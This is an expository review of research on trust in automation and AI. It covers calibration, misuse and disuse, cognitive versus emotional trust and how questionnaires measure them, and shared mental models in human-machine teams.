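# Shared mental models and calibrated trust in human-machine teams: cognitive and emotional trust

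## Trust, reliance and calibration: the basic terms

A human-machine team consists of one or more people who share a task with an automated system, such as a pilot with an autopilot, a plant operator with an automatic pump controller, or a programmer with a language model that writes code. The machine is sometimes wrong, and the person usually remains responsible for the result, so the person must repeatedly judge whether to let the machine act or to step in. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have linked that judgement to trust since the 1970s. They ask how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do, and whether trust based on evidence of competence (cognitive trust) works differently from trust based on feeling (emotional trust). They also study people's understanding of the machine (their mental models), which team members need to partly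 share.

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of studies on autopilots, process plants, car navigation aids and simulated factories. Lee and See define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This definition is broad enough to include today's language models.

### Trust and reliance

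Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust does not apply when the outcome is certain or when nothing the person cares about depends on the agent.

Calling trust an "attitude" settles an older dispute over its definition. Some authors had defined trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to take a risk, and others as the state of being at risk. Lee and See sorted these definitions using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may believe that a controller has held the temperature steady all week. Trust is the attitude that grows out of such beliefs. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow,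 either letting the machine act or following its advice.

Reliance depends on more than trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it, or setting it up may take more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In early 1990s experiments with a simulated plant, reviewed by Lee and See, operators who had little trust in the automatic controller and a good deal of confidence in themselves tended to use manual control. People also rely on machines they do not much trust, because they have no alternative or want to save work. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction between trust and reliance to language models. The influences on reliance they listed besides trust include saving time, reducing workload, avoiding risks and exploring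 what the system can do.

Researchers do not always measure trust and reliance separately. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that studies of calibrated trust and studies of appropriate reliance use largely the same measures, such as how often a user follows the machine's predictions. This measure cannot show whether a user followed the machine out of trust or because they were in a hurry. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that users' questionnaire ratings of trust do not show whether they rely on the advice in the right cases.

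### Misuse, disuse, complacency and bias

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called relying too much on automation misuse and relying too little on it disuse. A programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole, despite knowing enough to spot it, misuses the tool. Lee and See give an example of disuse from fieldwork in the 1980s, in which paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost whatever benefit the controllers offered. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

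Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which can far outnumber real ones when the dangerous condition is rare. Suppose the condition is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of real cases but also goes off in 1% of the others. In 100,000 checks, the alarm catches 99 of the 100 real cases and gives 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. The crew learns to ignore the device, even though an engineer may describe it as 99% accurate. Parasuraman and Riley argued that this happens when designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is.

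Complacency and automation bias describe how misuse comes about. Complacency means that the operator checks a machine too little, usually because it has been reliable, and misses malfunctions that someone doing the job by hand would have caught. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other information, even when that information is correct and contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, where the person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) studied the two together, which most researchers had previously kept apart, and found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

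The experiments that Lee and See reviewed fit that finding. In a 1989 study, people whose only job was to watch the automation detected almost all of its failures. In a 1993 study, people who monitored a highly reliable system while doing other tasks missed failures. Follow-up work in 1994 and 1996 found the same with experienced pilots and with rare faults. Whether this is complacency is debatable. Neville Moray, a pioneer of this research, objected that rarely checking a machine that rarely fails can be the best use of limited attention, and that even an ideal monitor would then miss some failures. A missed failure is therefore weak evidence of overtrust unless we also know how often the operator should have checked.

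When a machine gives advice, researchers can count errors in reliance case by case, but studies differ in which cases they count. Suppose a user would have given a wrong answer without advice, the machine gives the same wrong answer, and the user keeps it. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used an approach that counts this as over-reliance, because the user accepted bad advice. Another ten used an approach that considers only cases where the user and machine initially disagreed, so it excludes this one because the advice changed nothing. The same behaviour can therefore produce different error rates in different papers. It also matters that 20 of the 22 studies tested novices and that seven simulated the AI.

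Both errors appear with current systems. *AI, Take the Wheel* (May 2026) studied human teams that answered questions with the help of two AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities to take up correct help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Both rates are low, but when one of the two systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team passed over the correct alternative 64.5% of the time.

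### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Misuse and disuse describe behaviour, and Lee and See used parallel terms for the attitude of trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability and tends to lead to misuse. Undertrust, which they called distrust, falls short of that capability and tends to lead to disuse. More trust is therefore not always better, and they advised engineers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

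Calibration concerns the level of trust, while resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. An operator might work with several machines, the worst right half the time and the best nearly always, and trust them all about equally, at a level that suits the average. This operator's trust has poor resolution because a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust.

Functional specificity is the degree to which a person's trust differs between a machine's separate functions and modes. When it is high, a pilot might trust an autopilot's altitude hold more than its handling of an approach. When it is low, one level of trust covers the whole system. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust changes with time and circumstances. A driver's trust in lane-keeping has high temporal specificity if it drops when snow covers the markings and returns when the road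 clears, and low temporal specificity if it reflects only the system's average performance over the past year.

People can trust one part of a system more or less than another, which is called functional specificity. Lee and See noted that in process-plant simulations of the 1990s, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. The usual measures of trust are poorly suited to detecting this specificity. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) observes that much empirical work still uses a single global rating, even though calibration is a relation between trust and capability under particular conditions.

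Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured something close to calibration and resolution for language models. They showed 301 participants questions with a model's explained answers and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They then compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which participants never saw. The "calibration gap" is the difference between human and model confidence in how well each matches accuracy, and the "discrimination gap" is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. Participants overestimated accuracy when they read the models' default explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even where the extra length did not improve accuracy. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now several generations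 old, so the size of the gaps may have changed, but the two measures remain useful.

### Performance, process and purpose

What could a person base well-matched trust on? Lee and See distinguished three kinds of information about a machine.

Performance is what the machine does, including its record, its reliability and its ability to achieve the operator's goals. An operator can observe it directly, given enough time and feedback. Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. For example, an operator who knows that a lane-keeping system follows painted lines can expect trouble on a snow-covered road without having driven on one. Purpose is why the designers built the machine and what range of uses they intended. In Lee and See's account, a machine has no intentions of its own but reflects those of its designers. An operator can learn these from a manual or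 a training course.

The scheme adapts Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's account of trust between people, which names ability, integrity and benevolence as the grounds for trusting someone. Between people, these grounds often develop in sequence, from observed reliability to faith in the other's motives, and early theorists expected the same with machines. Muir and Moray found the reverse in their 1996 experiments. Operators who had read a description of the machine's purpose began with faith and judged its dependability and predictability later. Lee and See concluded that there is no fixed order. Trust grows from whatever information is available, and a new operator typically has a description of the machine's purpose but no record of its performance.

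People can also infer one of the three from another. Someone who understands the process can estimate performance in untested conditions, and a long record of performance gives clues to the process behind it. Lee and See argued that trust based on several of the three tends to be more stable than trust based on only one.

### Why the average is not enough

A simple example shows how much specificity matters. A machine handles equal numbers of two types of case, A and B. It is right on 90% of type A and 60% of type B, while the operator, working alone, is right on 75% of both.

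| When the operator relies on the machine | Correct on type A | Correct on type B | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Never | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Only on type A | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Only on type B | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |

An operator who has watched the machine for months and correctly concluded that it is right three times in four has calibrated trust in the overall sense. But here the operator is also right three times in four, so knowing the machine's average doesn't help the operator decide whether to rely on it. Always relying on the machine and never relying on it give the same accuracy on average.

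An operator may also rely on the machine for only some cases of each type. Let *a* be the share of type A cases on which the operator relies on it, and *b* the share of type B cases. If the operator's choice within each type is unrelated to who is right, overall accuracy is 0.75 + 0.075 × (*a* − *b*), so only the difference between *a* and *b* matters. Relying on the machine for half the cases of each type gives 75%. An operator who recognises the types imperfectly, and relies on the machine for 80% of type A and 20% of type B, reaches 79.5%. An operator who relies on it more for type B than for type A falls below 75%, the accuracy with no machine.

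Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, proved more generally that whatever decides whether the person or the machine answers needs calibration fine enough to locate where each is better. They define calibration relative to a way of grouping the cases: a predictor is calibrated if, within each group, its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. The weakest form puts every case into one group, and finer groupings give stronger forms. Their decider is a computer model, but an operator choosing when to rely on the machine has the same job. In the example, one group gives the operator a choice of 75% against 75%, which is no basis for choosing. Two groups give 90% against 75% in the first and 60% against 75% in the second, so the operator can choose the better option in each.

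Whether a team can exceed 82.5% accuracy depends on whether the person and the machine fail on the same cases. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) treats this overlap as central to whether AI help improves accuracy at all. If the operator also fails on every type A case that the machine gets wrong, and the machine also fails on every type B case that the operator gets wrong, the team cannot exceed 82.5%. If their errors are independent, at least one of them is right on 97.5% of type A cases and 90% of type B cases, so a team that always chose the right answer when either had it would reach 93.75%.

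To get there, however, the operator would have to recognise individual errors, and a machine's stated confidence may be of limited help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes that a model can be well calibrated on average while assigning the same confidence to its right and wrong answers. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), reducing a language model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its less confident answers means discarding more than half of its correct ones.

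So the operator has to sort the cases, which in practice are not labelled A or B. A tally of past results gives only the overall 75%. To split that figure, the operator must have some idea which features of a case make the machine fail, and must be able to see those features before the outcome is known. Researchers call such an idea a mental model, meaning a person's internal picture of how something works, used to explain and predict what it will do. For someone working with a fallible machine, the most valuable part of that picture is the error boundary, the line between the cases the machine handles correctly and those it gets wrong. A person who knows roughly where the line runs, and why, can judge which side a case falls on even when it is new to both the person and the machine.

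## Cognitive and emotional trust: theory and questionnaire studies

An operator who knows roughly where a machine fails has good reason to trust it in some cases and not in others. Trust based on this kind of knowledge is cognitive. Emotional trust, which many papers call affective or affect-based trust, comes from liking a partner, feeling at ease with them or believing that they care about you. If emotional trust can last after cognitive trust has fallen, an operator may learn exactly where a machine fails and still rely on it there. Researchers first distinguished the two kinds of trust for couples and colleagues, and much of the questionnaire evidence still concerns trust between people.

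### From close relationships to the workplace

The sociologists Lewis and Weigert argued in *Trust as a Social Reality* (1985) that trust has a cognitive and an emotional dimension. The cognitive dimension is that people choose whom to trust, "in which respects and under what circumstances", for what they take to be good reasons. This trust can be specific, so a person may trust a colleague's arithmetic but not their punctuality. The emotional dimension is the bond between the two people, and a betrayal causes outrage because it damages that bond. Because the bond is with the whole person, it offers little help in telling what they do well from what they do badly.

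Psychologists who studied close relationships made similar distinctions. In 1982 Johnson-George and Swap measured "reliableness" and "emotional trust" separately. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) studied 47 couples, together for about nine years on average, and distinguished predictability, dependability and faith. According to PsyToolkit, an online library of psychological tests, they defined faith as "feelings of confidence in the relationship" and in the caring one expects from the partner in an uncertain future. This definition combines a feeling with an expectation about the partner's behavior, and later questionnaires kept this combination.

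McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, applied the distinction to the workplace and wrote the questionnaire that most later studies used. He surveyed 194 managers and professionals, reached through an executive MBA programme in southern California. Each initial recruit chose two colleagues from other departments, one they worked well with and one they worked less well with, so that the sample would include weak relationships. The three then answered questions about one another, and someone else, usually a superior, rated their performance. This gave 175 complete manager-colleague pairs.

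To build the questionnaire, McAllister collected 48 possible items and asked eleven scholars of organisational behaviour to sort them. Twenty looked unambiguous, and a pretest cut these to eleven, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six items cover cognitive trust, including that the colleague's track record gives no reason to doubt their competence and that the colleague will not make the respondent's job harder through careless work. The other five cover emotional trust, including that both people would feel a sense of loss if one of them moved to another post, and that the respondent can talk freely to the colleague about difficulties at work and know that the colleague will want to listen.

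McAllister then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. A model with one factor for each kind of trust fitted the answers acceptably. The two scores had a correlation of 0.63, so managers who rated a colleague high on one tended to do so on the other. The model fitted significantly worse when McAllister set the correlation between the two factors to 1. The two sets of items therefore did not measure exactly the same thing, although this test cannot show what either set measures.

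### What predicted each kind of trust

McAllister expected cognitive trust to be higher when the colleague performed reliably, had strong professional credentials or shared the manager's ethnic background, but none of the three predicted it. Cognitive trust is meant to track reliable performance, but the colleagues rated their own reliability, averaging 6.2 out of 7 with little spread, so the measure could hardly separate good performers from poor ones. Superiors' ratings of a colleague's performance correlated more strongly with the manager's cognitive trust (0.40) than with emotional trust (0.18). McAllister suggested that the colleague's reputation might explain the link with cognitive trust.

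Emotional trust was easier to predict. It was higher when the manager and colleague interacted often and when the colleague was friendly in ways the job did not require, such as listening to the manager's worries or taking a personal interest. Practical help, such as covering for an absence or sharing a heavy workload, made no difference. The strongest predictor of emotional trust was cognitive trust, which fits McAllister's view that people must find a colleague dependable before they will form an emotional bond. However, everyone answered the survey only once, so the results cannot establish which kind of trust came first, and McAllister could not test whether emotional trust also influenced cognitive trust.

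McAllister also wanted to use the survey to test whether managers with high cognitive trust monitored their colleagues less, a question that matters for work with machines too. Answers to the items on monitoring and self-protection were statistically indistinguishable from low cognitive trust, so McAllister dropped those items and left the hypothesis untested. When people report that they need to keep an eye on a colleague, they may only be expressing distrust in other words. To find out whether trust reduces checking, researchers have to observe the checking itself, as they did in the complacency experiments.

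### How emotional trust could outlive its evidence

McAllister argued that a mature emotional bond may no longer depend on the beliefs it grew from. In this account, a manager who has seen a colleague work dependably reads the colleague's friendly acts as real concern rather than an attempt to win favour. Over time, the manager comes to take that concern for granted. Later lapses are then "discounted in advance or explained away", so emotional trust can stay high even when the colleague's record no longer supports it.

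This would be bad for calibration, since trust that does not fall when performance falls will become overtrust. It could happen in two ways. Suppose a programmer has grown fond of a coding assistant and an update makes its answers worse. The programmer may blame each error on a badly worded request and so overestimate the assistant's reliability. Or the programmer may notice that the assistant has got worse but keep using it out of attachment. A clear record of errors might correct the overestimate in the first case, but in the second the programmer already knows about the decline.

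McAllister did not test any of this, and a one-time survey cannot follow a relationship through a lapse. The support came from earlier work, including Holmes and Rempel's research on close relationships and that of the psychologist Robert Zajonc, who wrote in 1980 that "affect often persists after a complete invalidation of its original cognitive basis". The argument also depends on people seeing good motives in a partner, and it is not obvious that they see any in an autopilot or a pump controller.

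### How the idea reached machines

In 2004 Lee and See described three processes by which people turn information into trust. In the analytic process, a person weighs evidence, for instance by estimating from experience how likely the machine is to fail. Lee and See thought that theories built on this process alone overstate how much people calculate. In the analogical process, which is less demanding, a person places the machine in a familiar category or relies on rules, reputation and gossip. In a 1995 study they cite, people responded more slowly to warnings when some were false alarms, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect. In the affective process, a person responds emotionally when the machine confirms or violates their expectations.

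The three processes interact, and Lee and See argued that feelings influence analysis more than the reverse. They drew on 1990s neurological studies of a gambling task. Healthy players showed a skin response, a physical sign of emotion, before risky choices and began to avoid those choices before they could say the choices were risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex did much worse, although their reasoning was intact. Lee and See also quoted a boiler operator who had judged the boiler by its sounds, its smells and the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable when computerisation removed these cues.

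In these examples, feelings help people notice trouble early, whereas McAllister expected feelings to stop people from noticing it. Both can be right because the feelings differ. Sudden unease is a response to what is happening now and can make trust more sensitive to a change in the machine, while attachment builds over months and changes slowly. Researchers who treat both as "affect" in trust could therefore find that feelings improve or damage calibration, depending on which they measured.

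Lee and See warned against applying findings about trust between people directly to machines. Trust between people is usually mutual, and each person knows the other is forming a view of them. In an experiment from 2000, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. The same automatic controller always took over, but some participants believed they were handing over to another operator. Their decisions depended partly on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared. Participants who knew the controller was a machine showed no such effect, and their decisions followed their trust in it more closely. In a 2002 brain-scan study of a cooperation game, one brain region responded to cooperation from both people and computers, while another responded only to cooperation from people. The computers in these studies did not hold conversations, so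 the difference may be smaller with today's systems.

Madsen and Gregor's human-computer trust scale (2000), a questionnaire for systems that help people make decisions, had already applied the distinction to computers. It has three cognitive parts (reliability, technical competence and understandability) and two emotional ones (faith and personal attachment). The faith items include believing the system's advice without being certain it is correct. The attachment items include liking to use the system and feeling a sense of loss if it were no longer available. According to Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short guide to the scale, the emotional parts were the strongest indicators of trust, but nobody had yet reported a full validation.

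Both emotional parts are hard to interpret. Someone who agrees with the faith items is willing to believe the system beyond the evidence, which can lead to overtrust, but that is not the same as having a feeling. The item about loss closely follows McAllister's, in which a manager who would feel a loss if a colleague moved away probably feels affection for the colleague. Someone who would feel a loss without their software may be fond of it, or may only be thinking of the extra work.

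Twenty years later, Glikson and Woolley organised two decades of experiments around the same two concepts in *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They covered robots, virtual agents such as chatbots, and AI embedded in other software where users may not notice it. They tied emotional trust to human likeness, and cognitive trust to the machine's tangibility (whether people can see or touch it), transparency (whether they can tell how it works) and reliability. They cautioned that most of the evidence came from short experiments with small samples, in which trust may develop differently than over months of work with real consequences.

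Cognitive trust is not always better calibrated than emotional trust, because people can hold false beliefs about a machine's competence as easily as misplaced feelings about it. Glikson and Woolley list both reliability and tangibility as factors in cognitive trust, but of the two, only reliability is evidence of what a machine can do. A robot with a body may be no more competent than the same program on a screen. Cognitive trust does have the advantage that people can check the claims it rests on against the machine's record.

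In *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that emotional trust matters more when a system seems human and people use it constantly, and that cognitive trust matters more when a mistake could be fatal, as with self-driving cars or medical AI. These hypotheses conflict when both conditions hold, for instance when someone asks a friendly chatbot about chest pain.

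### Do the questionnaires measure feelings?

Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022) made the main challenge to the distinction in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, arguing that the usual measures of emotional trust mostly measure belief. Psychologists define affect as emotion and mood, but McAllister's emotional items are largely about the relationship, such as whether the colleague would respond with care. Someone could believe that on good evidence without feeling anything in particular. They also pointed out that Lewis and Weigert had counted the expectation of kindness among the good reasons for cognitive trust, so the boundary had moved between 1985 and 1995.

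To test the objection, they asked 31 experts with doctorates in organisational behaviour or psychology to classify 64 items from five trust questionnaires. The experts could call each item cognitive, affective or other. For McAllister's cognitive items, 74% of the judgements were "cognitive". For the emotional items, only 43% were "affective", while 23% were "cognitive" and about a third were "other". The five emotional items differed widely:

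| McAllister's emotional trust items, in short | Cognitive | Affective | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would feel a loss if one were transferred | 4 | 25 | 2 |
| The two freely share ideas, feelings and hopes | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Both have made emotional investments in the relationship | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| The colleague would respond caringly to problems | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| The colleague will want to hear about difficulties at work | 7 | 3 | 21 |

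Only the item about loss received a large majority. McAllister's eleven scholars had found all five items unambiguous, but they had used McAllister's definition of affect-based trust, which includes care and concern. Legood and colleagues gave their experts definitions from research on attitudes, which separate beliefs from feelings more strictly. Much of the disagreement between the two panels is therefore about what "affective" covers.

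The experts' answers also depended on wording. One of the five questionnaires has six items on a colleague's ability. For five of them, no expert chose "affective", but ten of the 31 experts chose it for the sixth, which begins "I feel very confident". People often say "I feel" when they mean "I think", so the phrase is weak evidence that an item measures an emotion. Adding "I feel" to every item would improve a questionnaire's score in this kind of test without making it a better measure of feelings.

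Legood and colleagues concluded that the field had been comparing two sets of beliefs, one about the person and one about the relationship. In their view, trust is a single willingness to be vulnerable that can have many bases, of which real emotions and moods are among the least studied. If this holds for machines, a user who scores high on "emotional trust" may simply believe that the system will respond helpfully, and evidence could correct that belief like any other.

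### Do the two scores behave differently?

Even if the labels are wrong, the two sets of items might still measure different things. Legood and colleagues reviewed 184 studies, 86% of which used McAllister's questionnaire or a version of it, and pooled the 106 suitable for meta-analysis. Nearly all concerned trust in leaders or co-workers. The correlation between the two scores was 0.77 for leaders and 0.69 for co-workers. *Trust and team performance* (de Jong, Dirks and Gillespie, 2016), an earlier meta-analysis of 112 studies of trust within teams, found a similar correlation of 0.76. Legood and colleagues cite that result as a reason to doubt that the two kinds of trust are distinct.

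The figures from Legood and colleagues' own meta-analysis are higher than the raw correlations because they are corrected for measurement error. Random error in answers makes two scores look less related than they are. To correct for it, researchers divide the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. McAllister's raw correlation was 0.63 and the reliabilities were 0.91 and 0.89, so the corrected figure is 0.63 / √(0.91 × 0.89), or 0.70. This is almost identical to the pooled figure for co-workers, so the later studies largely agree with McAllister's result.

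A correlation of 0.76 means that the two scores share about 58% of their variation (0.76 squared is 0.58). This large overlap has several possible explanations. Competent colleagues may also tend to be considerate, and liking someone may make them seem more competent. The same person also fills in both sets of items in one sitting, and a generous mood will raise both scores. Cognitive and emotional trust would still be different things under any of these explanations, but their effects would be hard to separate in a survey.

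A better test is whether the two scores correlate with different outcomes. In the meta-analysis, they mostly did not. Emotional trust in a leader had a corrected correlation of 0.25 with job performance, and cognitive trust had one of 0.22. For job satisfaction, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.41. Legood and colleagues found no significant difference across nine outcomes and related measures.

However, they treated two correlations as different only if the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, which is a strict criterion because intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is significant. The largest gap was for helping beyond the requirements of the job, where the raw correlation was 0.34 with emotional trust and 0.23 with cognitive trust. If the two estimates were independent, that gap would be about 2.3 standard errors, above the usual significance threshold of about 2.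 It also fits McAllister's idea that emotional trust makes people more willing to help. But this was one of nine comparisons, so chance could have produced the gap.

Few studies tested directly whether one factor or two fitted the answers better, but several of those that did favoured two. In a 2008 study of newly formed teams, one factor fitted better after three weeks and two factors after five. This suggests that people need some shared history before their feelings about a partner separate from their judgement of its work. But in a 2005 negotiation experiment that used a different questionnaire, emotional trust formed quickly and influenced how people saw the negotiation, while cognitive trust built up step by step. The negotiation result would be more worrying for a machine with a friendly voice, because users would become attached to it before they had seen much of its performance.

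### Experiments on reliance and disclosure

Cognition-based and affect-based trust usually rise and fall together, so surveys cannot easily separate them, but experiments can. *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions* (Gill, Vreeker-Williamson and colleagues, 2024) reports three such experiments on trust in human colleagues. In the first, 224 students imagined leading an important project with help from a junior consultant called Peter. Each student read one of four descriptions, which varied Peter's performance and the student's relationship with him separately. Peter either had top grades and finished his work on time, or had mediocre grades and was often late. The students were also told either that they liked Peter and that he really listened, or that they did not like him and that he did not listen.

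The participants then said how willing they would be to rely on Peter, for example by letting him give a presentation in their place, and to disclose things to him, such as trouble at home that was affecting their work. Gill and colleagues call the first a reliance intention, meaning a stated willingness to rely on someone rather than observed behaviour. A second experiment, with 238 students, used new descriptions of a colleague called John. In the third, 354 full-time workers wrote about a real colleague who fitted one of the four combinations, and answered the questions with that colleague in mind.

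| Trust in the colleague | Reliance: Peter | Reliance: John | Reliance: real colleague | Disclosure: Peter | Disclosure: John | Disclosure: real colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds high | 6.34 | 4.21 | 4.62 | 6.05 | 3.75 | 4.12 |
| Only cognitive high | 5.56 | 3.37 | 3.64 | 4.12 | 2.88 | 2.13 |
| Only emotional high | 5.30 | 3.38 | 2.70 | 5.80 | 3.46 | 3.47 |
| Both kinds low | 4.70 | 2.77 | 2.23 | 4.13 | 2.70 | 1.83 |

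*Average willingness in the experiments by Gill and colleagues, on a nine-point scale for Peter and five-point scales for John and the real colleagues.*

In all three experiments, high cognitive trust could not replace emotional trust for disclosure. Participants were no more willing to confide in a Peter they disliked when he was competent (4.12) than when he was incompetent (4.13). For reliance on a fictional colleague, one kind of trust could replace the other. Participants were about as willing to rely on someone competent but cold as on someone warm but careless. With real colleagues, however, workers were much more willing to rely on the competent colleague they were not close to (3.64) than on the friend who made mistakes (2.70).

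The experiment with real colleagues is the better guide to working life, and its results are mostly reassuring, since people put competence first when deciding whom to rely on. But warmth still had an effect, as workers were more willing to rely on an incompetent colleague who was a friend (2.70) than on one who was not (2.23). If the same holds for machines, a friendly manner would lead people to rely on a poor system somewhat more than they should.

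In all three experiments, participants who read or wrote about a colleague they liked also rated that colleague as more competent and dependable. Feelings could affect cognitive trust in this way, as in the example of the programmer who excuses a coding assistant's errors. The result could also come from a flaw in the descriptions. Participants read that the likeable Peter gave constructive advice and that the likeable John was constructive and helpful, which partly suggests competence.

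These experiments partly answer Legood and colleagues by showing that beliefs about a colleague's competence and a warm relationship with the colleague have different effects, which a survey correlation of 0.76 could easily hide. The two scores were also much less correlated in the experiments with fictional colleagues (0.29 and 0.37) than with real ones (0.60), so part of the overlap in surveys probably arises because the two qualities tend to occur together in real relationships.

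They do not show that feelings caused the difference. A worker who believes that a colleague will listen kindly has good reason to confide in them, even without any emotion. The measures of emotional trust and disclosure are also very similar, since one covers being able to talk freely about problems and the other willingness to do so. With real colleagues, the two correlated at 0.86. The strong link between emotional trust and disclosure is therefore partly a result of overlapping questions. This objection applies less to the effect of warmth on reliance, because handing someone a work task does not resemble any of the emotional trust items.

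### What automation questionnaires capture and miss

Most research on automation does not use McAllister's questionnaire. A common choice is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements, some about the system, such as that it is reliable, dependable or deceptive, and some about themselves, such as that they are wary of it. The statements about themselves may pick up feelings, but researchers usually combine all the answers into one overall score, or into one for trust and one for distrust. Neither method distinguishes cognitive from emotional trust. An overall score, like any single rating, also hides functional specificity.

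The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which Malle and Ullman published in 2021 for research on robots, makes more distinctions than the Jian scale. Its short version has 16 items, down from an initial 62, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), an entry in an online catalogue of questionnaires about robots. Half the items cover performance, with words such as "predictable", "consistent" and "capable". The other half cover moral trust, meaning whether the robot seems ethical and sincere. Separating the two is useful because a user may find a robot competent and still doubt its honesty. However, all of these words describe the robot. A person can judge a robot sincere without feeling any attachment to it, so the moral half measures beliefs about character and does not fill the gap.

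The two questionnaires have also had uneven testing. The catalogue's reviewers found no report that Malle and Ullman had tested whether their items measure what they are meant to. They also had doubts about how the Jian scale was developed. Jian and colleagues tested single words, but the final questionnaire uses full statements, and it is unclear whether they tested those. The groups of words behind the scale also seem to match those people used for trust between humans. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) later found the Jian scale valid and reliable in two studies with a range of AI applications. This supports using the scale to measure trust in current AI, but its general score does not measure emotional trust specifically.

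Research on AI shows the same imbalance. Aquilino and colleagues examined 45 journal articles, published before December 2023, that measured trust in AI systems such as chatbots, virtual assistants and medical AI. All but two measured at least one cognitive attribute, while only 24 measured an emotional one. The count of 24 is probably too high, because they classed benevolence as emotional. When Legood and colleagues gave their experts five items on benevolence, most classified every one as a belief. Shang and colleagues have since developed a scale for AI agents with separate cognitive and emotional parts.

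Researchers cannot test whether emotional trust persists after the evidence for it is gone unless they score it separately from cognitive trust. If a system fails and its users' overall trust barely changes, some users may have explained the failure away and still believe the system is reliable, while others may know it is unreliable but like it anyway. Both groups would have the same overall score, although a list of the system's errors could help the first group and would probably do little for the second.

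## Shared mental models: what they contain and how they are measured

A list of a system's errors is useful only to people who can use it to form a mental model of where the system fails. Members of a team also need a shared mental model, which means that their individual models of the task, the equipment and the team overlap or are compatible. The psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse introduced the idea around 1990 to explain how expert crews coordinate almost without speaking. Members who can predict what the others will do and need can act together even when there is no time to talk.

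### The four models

In 1993 Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that effective teams share four models. Take a pilot and a camera operator who are searching a hillside for a lost hiker, using a drone with a thermal camera:

| Model | What it covers | What the drone crew might share |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The tools and how they work | Rocks warmed by the sun look like people on the thermal camera |
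| Task | Procedures, strategies and likely problems | After a doubtful sighting, look again from lower down |
| Team interaction | Roles, and who tells whom what | When the operator calls "hold", the pilot stops first and asks why later |
| Teammates | Each other's skills, habits and weaknesses | The operator starts to miss things after twenty minutes at the screen |

Suppose the operator calls "hold" late on a sunny afternoon. The pilot stops the drone at once, as the two have agreed. She knows that warm rocks cause false sightings at this hour and that the operator has been at the screen for half an hour, so she doubts the sighting and starts to descend before the operator asks. She has used all four models to respond to a single word from the operator.

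Later researchers often merge the equipment and task models into "taskwork" and the other two into "teamwork".

### Agreement and accuracy

Similarity is how closely the members' models agree, and accuracy is how correct those models are. A team's models can be similar but inaccurate. If the pilot and the operator both believe that the thermal camera works as well in the afternoon as at dawn, they will coordinate smoothly but drain the battery investigating warm rocks. Neither will correct the other, because they share the same mistaken belief.

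On some matters, the crew only needs to agree. It makes no difference whether the drone turns left or right at the end of each strip, provided both people expect the same turn. In their review, *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2022) give the similar example of passing on the right in corridors. But the crew also needs to be right about how a thermal camera behaves in sunlight, because that is a matter of fact.

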